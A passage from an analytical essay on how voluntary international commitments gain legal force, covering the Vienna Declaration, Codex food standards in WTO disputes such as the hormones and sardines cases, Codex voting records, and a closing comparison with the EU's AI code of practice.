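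American policy papers from 2001 would be the most useful record. If they recommended voluntary reporting as a way to placate allies after rejecting the protocol, that would be evidence that voluntary reporting displaced binding verification. If they treated the reports as irrelevant, the reports were probably just what remained when the negotiations failed. Government papers from 1986 could show whether any state then wanted compulsory inspections and accepted the exchanges as a substitute. In the current talks, it would be evidence of displacement if states opposed to verification cited better reporting as a reason for doing without it.

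### Promises that change how a treaty reads

Political promises can also guide how courts read a treaty, as conference decisions did for the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. According to the United Nations' International Law Commission, a promise counts in this way only if it reflects a common understanding of the treaty that the parties know of and accept.

The clearest example among biological weapons promises is the members' agreement that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) covers use. Article I bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but doesn't mention using them. The Seventh BWC Review Conference (2011) reaffirmed that any use for other than peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". Members filled an apparent gap in the treaty without amending it.

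The annual reports have not had the same effect. In 1986, members linked them to the treaty's duty to consult and cooperate, so persistently refusing to report could count against a state that also refused to answer questions. But states widely treat reporting as a political commitment, and the United Nations General Assembly still calls on members to take part.

The Vienna Declaration is a closer case. Its principles concern how to carry out the convention's objective, and members adopted them by consensus and reaffirmed them in 2017 and 2023. But the American envoy called the declaration a "political commitment", and members chose it because they were unwilling to change the law. Members also interpret it differently. The German Environment Ministry's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety adopted* describes a commitment to bring existing plants up to the principles for new ones as far as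 possible, which is more than the United States had been willing to accept as law.

Article 18 obliges members to take "appropriate steps" on design and construction. An international court could reasonably use the declaration to decide which steps are appropriate for a new reactor, since members largely agree on what it says about new reactors. The declaration would give the court much less guidance on a reactor from 1975, because it leaves the government to judge which improvements are practicable.

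## Voluntary food standards under World Trade Organization rules

An international court could use the Vienna Declaration to interpret an older treaty, but no treaty requires it to. Voluntary food standards gained legal weight more directly. When governments founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, they adopted an agreement that requires members to base their food safety rules on international standards, which other bodies had written as recommendations.

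The main international body that sets food standards is the Codex Alimentarius Commission. Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, founded it in 1963. Its member governments agree on standards for matters such as hygiene, labelling and the amount of a drug that may remain in meat. For drug limits, independent scientists first assess which residues are safe. The draft limit then goes through up to eight steps before members adopt it, by vote if they can't reach consensus.

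Adopting a standard at Codex has never obliged a government to apply it. Before 1995, a government could notify the Commission that it accepted a standard, but few did. For its 1991 session, the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1991) received written replies from 12 of its 138 members, though some delegations added information at the meeting. When members adopted limits for a cattle drug in 2023, countries could still choose not to put them into law (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023).

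### What the 1995 agreement requires

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* lets governments protect health but is meant to stop them from using health rules to shut out foreign food. A rule must be based on scientific evidence and go no further than necessary. Under Article 3, members "shall base" their rules on international standards where these exist, with some exceptions.

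Suppose a Codex standard allows a small residue of a growth drug in beef. An importing country then has three options.

| The country's rule | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Adopts the whole standard | The WTO presumes that the rule complies, unless another member shows otherwise |
| Builds on the standard but adopts only part of it | No presumption for or against the rule |
| Bans the drug or sets a stricter limit | The country needs a scientific justification, including a risk assessment |

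In all three cases, the complaining country must first present evidence that the rule breaks the agreement. If it wins and the other country keeps the rule, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate with higher tariffs.

### The hormones case

The European Community, now part of the EU, banned growth hormones for cattle in the 1980s and refused imports of meat from treated animals. In 1995 Codex adopted residue limits for five of the hormones. The United States asked for a WTO panel less than a year later, and Canada followed.

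The panel ruled that "based on" a standard meant the same as "conform to" it. It also reasoned that because a rule that conforms to a standard is presumed to comply with WTO law, a government whose rule doesn't conform must prove that it complies. Europe appealed to the Appellate Body, which was then the WTO's highest tribunal. The WTO published the Appellate Body's report in January 1998.

The Appellate Body rejected both points. It noted that the two phrases have different ordinary meanings and that the negotiators had used them in neighbouring paragraphs, presumably on purpose. Its most important reason was that the panel's reading would have turned Codex standards from recommendations into binding norms that members had to conform to immediately, whereas the agreement treats harmonised rules as a future goal. The Appellate Body would not "lightly assume" that sovereign states had accepted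 this heavier obligation without much more specific language. The International Court of Justice was less deferential to governments when it read the word "will" in the Paris Agreement as prescriptive.

The Appellate Body called the panel's reasoning on the burden of proof a non sequitur. The presumption may encourage governments to adopt Codex standards, but a government that declines doesn't bear a special burden of proof, which would often amount to a penalty.

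Europe still lost because the Appellate Body found that its studies did not support the ban. The Appellate Body held that a government has a right to choose a higher level of protection than Codex does, but that a risk assessment must reasonably support the resulting rule. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, Europe commissioned 17 more studies and announced in May 1999 that it would keep the ban, and in July the United States and Canada obtained permission to retaliate and imposed duties on European goods.

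The Codex limits may have mattered less to this result than they seem to, because the duty to assess risks applies whether or not a standard exists. Europe's ban also covered a sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, for which Codex had no limit, and the Appellate Body ruled against that part of the ban too. The limits made the American case easier to present, since Europe was defending a ban on substances for which an international body had set acceptable residues.

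### The sardines case

A second dispute arose under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a companion treaty that covers matters such as product labels. A 1989 European regulation allowed only preserved *Sardina pilchardus*, a species caught in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". Peru exports a different species, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard from 1978 lets producers sell 20 other species, including Peru's, as sardines if they add a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines".

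Article 2.4 of the companion treaty tells members to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" their technical rules, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Europe made three main arguments against applying it, and the Appellate Body rejected each in its 2002 report, which the WTO published:

- Europe said the duty applied only when a government was preparing a new rule. The Appellate Body held that it also covers old rules still in force. Otherwise, as the panel had pointed out, governments could escape a future standard by legislating first.
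- Europe said that only standards adopted by consensus count. The Appellate Body observed that the negotiators had taken their definition of a standard from an existing guide and left out its requirement of consensus. Nor did the record show that members had been divided in 1978.
- Europe said it had used the standard, because its regulation copied the clause reserving the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*. The Appellate Body replied that a government must take account of all the relevant parts. It compared Europe's claim that the regulation did not concern other species with saying that a minimum driving age of 16 doesn't concern people under 16.

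The Appellate Body held only that a standard can't be the basis of a rule that contradicts it, and did not define "as a basis for" in general. It also disagreed with the panel about the burden of proof, holding that Peru had to prove that the standard suited Europe's aims, but found that Peru had done so. In 2003 the EU changed its regulation so that producers could sell other species as sardines if they added the scientific name.

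The voluntary standard constrained Europe more in this case than in the hormones case. The food safety agreement lets governments aim for more protection than Codex standards provide, while the agreement on technical barriers allows a departure only if the standard would be ineffective or unsuitable. A standard on fish labels could therefore be harder to depart from than one on drug residues.

Judging by the version number InforMEA gives, members revised the sardine standard in 1995, when the new trade rules had just taken effect. European governments could therefore have sought different wording, although they would have needed other members to agree. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to hold governments to a text that was voluntary when they agreed on it.

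In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body looked more closely at how a standard was developed. According to *Tuna* (2012), a legal commentary on the ruling, the Appellate Body accepted a broad range of bodies as standard-setters but checked whether they were open, transparent and impartial and worked by consensus. A standard developed through a poor procedure can therefore lose its legal effect under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

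### The votes on hormones and ractopamine

In 1991, before the WTO existed, Codex members voted against limits for four growth hormones, although Codex's own scientific advisers had found the hormones safe under specified conditions, according to *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards* in Resources. In 2012 they voted on ractopamine, a feed additive that keeps pigs lean.

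| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Adopt limits for four hormones | 12 | 27 | 9 | Rejected |
| 1995 | Postpone limits for five hormones | 28 | 31 | 5 | Rejected |
| 1995 | Adopt limits for five hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 | Adopted |
| 1995 | Postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a milk-production hormone | 33 | 31 | 6 | Postponed |
| 2012 | Adopt limits for ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 | Adopted |

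The 1995 figures come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report on that year's session, and the 2012 ractopamine vote count comes from WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one country had switched sides in 2012, the vote would have been tied.

The roll-call votes of 1991 and 1995 offer some evidence that legal weight changed how governments voted. In 1991 Finland, Norway and Sweden voted for the hormone limits even though they didn't allow farmers to use hormones for growth. They accepted the scientific assessment, and other delegates had pointed out that a country could ban the practice whatever Codex decided. In 1995 all three voted to postpone the limits, as did Switzerland, which had also supported them in 1991. Finland and Sweden had joined the EU that January and may simply have followed its position. Norway and Switzerland had not joined,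 so their votes are better evidence that a limit had become risky for a country with a ban. But they voted only to delay the decision until after a European conference on the subject, a milder step than rejecting the limits.

Other countries moved in the opposite direction. Eight of the nine that had abstained in 1991 opposed the postponement in 1995, as did six that had voted against the limits, including China and Indonesia. The final vote in 1995 was by secret ballot, at the request of the United States, so nobody can check whether these countries then voted to adopt the limits.

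The European Community's observer protested that the secret ballot contradicted the Commission's promises of transparency, and warned that the Community might rethink its participation in Codex. Several member states distanced themselves from the warning. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits "are not binding" on members, according to Hansard (1995). The statement was correct, but the United States requested a WTO panel six months later.

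The ractopamine vote led to a similar dispute. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called it a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests, because a Codex limit makes it easier to challenge countries that refuse such meat. In conclusions reprinted by 3tres3 (2012), EU ministers regretted that members had adopted the limits by a margin of two votes instead of by consensus. They also stressed that the EU still prohibited such drugs and imports of meat from treated animals, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012). A limit adopted by a narrow margin still has effect at the WTO. The hormone limits passed by four votes, and the panel and the Appellate Body both treated them as international standards.

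### Did legal weight make Codex more political or slower?

Veggeland and Borgen's *Negotiating international food standards* (2005) traced how governments' view of Codex changed once the WTO agreements referred to it. Scholars have drawn on this work to argue that the link gave large exporters and their industries a strong reason to shape standards to suit their trade. Smaller countries that depend on exports also have more reason to adopt the standards, since they can't absorb retaliation as easily as Europe did.

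The Commission's records support the view that members became more cautious. In 1995 France reserved its position on some cereal standards because other countries could cite even the optional provisions at the WTO. At the next session, in 1997, some delegations wanted to retitle some guidelines to avoid "unexpected WTO consequences", according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission. The WTO's representative replied that titles would probably make no difference, and that governments could have to justify their rules even where no Codex text existed. Members adopted the guidelines by 46 votes to 16. The United States, which had relied on Codex against Europe, objected that members had not had time to consider the impact on their own laws.

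Platforms that signed the EU's disinformation code could each drop commitments before these gained legal weight. Codex members share a single text, so a government that dislikes a proposed limit has to defeat or delay it. Delay also has legal value. After members failed to agree on limits for bovine somatotropin at a later session, IATP's *Consumer Representatives Applaud a Decision Today* welcomed the extra leeway this left governments. In 2015 members again declined to adopt the limits, despite a third scientific assessment, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). By then the proposal had been at the last step for 20 years.

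These cases don't show that Codex became slower overall. Growth drugs are unusually divisive, and Europe's ban predates the WTO. Members had already rejected their scientists' advice in 1991, although delegates were by then citing the trade negotiations that created the WTO. In 2023 members adopted limits for zilpaterol, another growth drug, over the opposition of the EU and several other countries, and approved every other proposal on the agenda, according to Leprêtre (2024). Researchers could test for a general slowdown by comparing how long standards on less controversial subjects took to go from proposal to adoption before and after 1995.

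The fight over zilpaterol also suggests that governments care about more than the risk of losing at the WTO. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, and a government that lost a case could then stall the ruling by appealing. Codex members still argued over zilpaterol until 2023. A Codex limit remains useful in trade negotiations, and adopting one strengthens the principle that science should decide such questions, as the USDA said when it presented the vote.

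The standards' effect on national law is less clear. Pereira argues in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?* that Codex standards "strip national regulators of their discretion" even though the standards aren't binding. This describes the sardines case better than the hormones case, since Europe kept its hormone ban. *Is Codex Alimentarius All Talk?*, a study of how countries take up the standards in their legislation, noted that researchers had rarely examined the standards' influence on national policy.

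### Comparison with the EU's AI code

Codex standards and the EU's code of practice for AI models both offer an easier way to comply with a vague duty, and those who decline the voluntary text are still bound by the duty. But Codex standards guide governments, which write them together and enforce them through complaints against one another, while the AI code guides companies that answer to a regulator. A government that adopts a Codex limit is presumed to comply, whereas a company that follows the AI code has only evidence that it complies. Europe's harmonised technical standards are a closer match for Codex because they do create a presumption of compliance. A country that departs from Codex can wait for a complaining country to present a case against it, but an AI developer that doesn't sign the code has to show the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.
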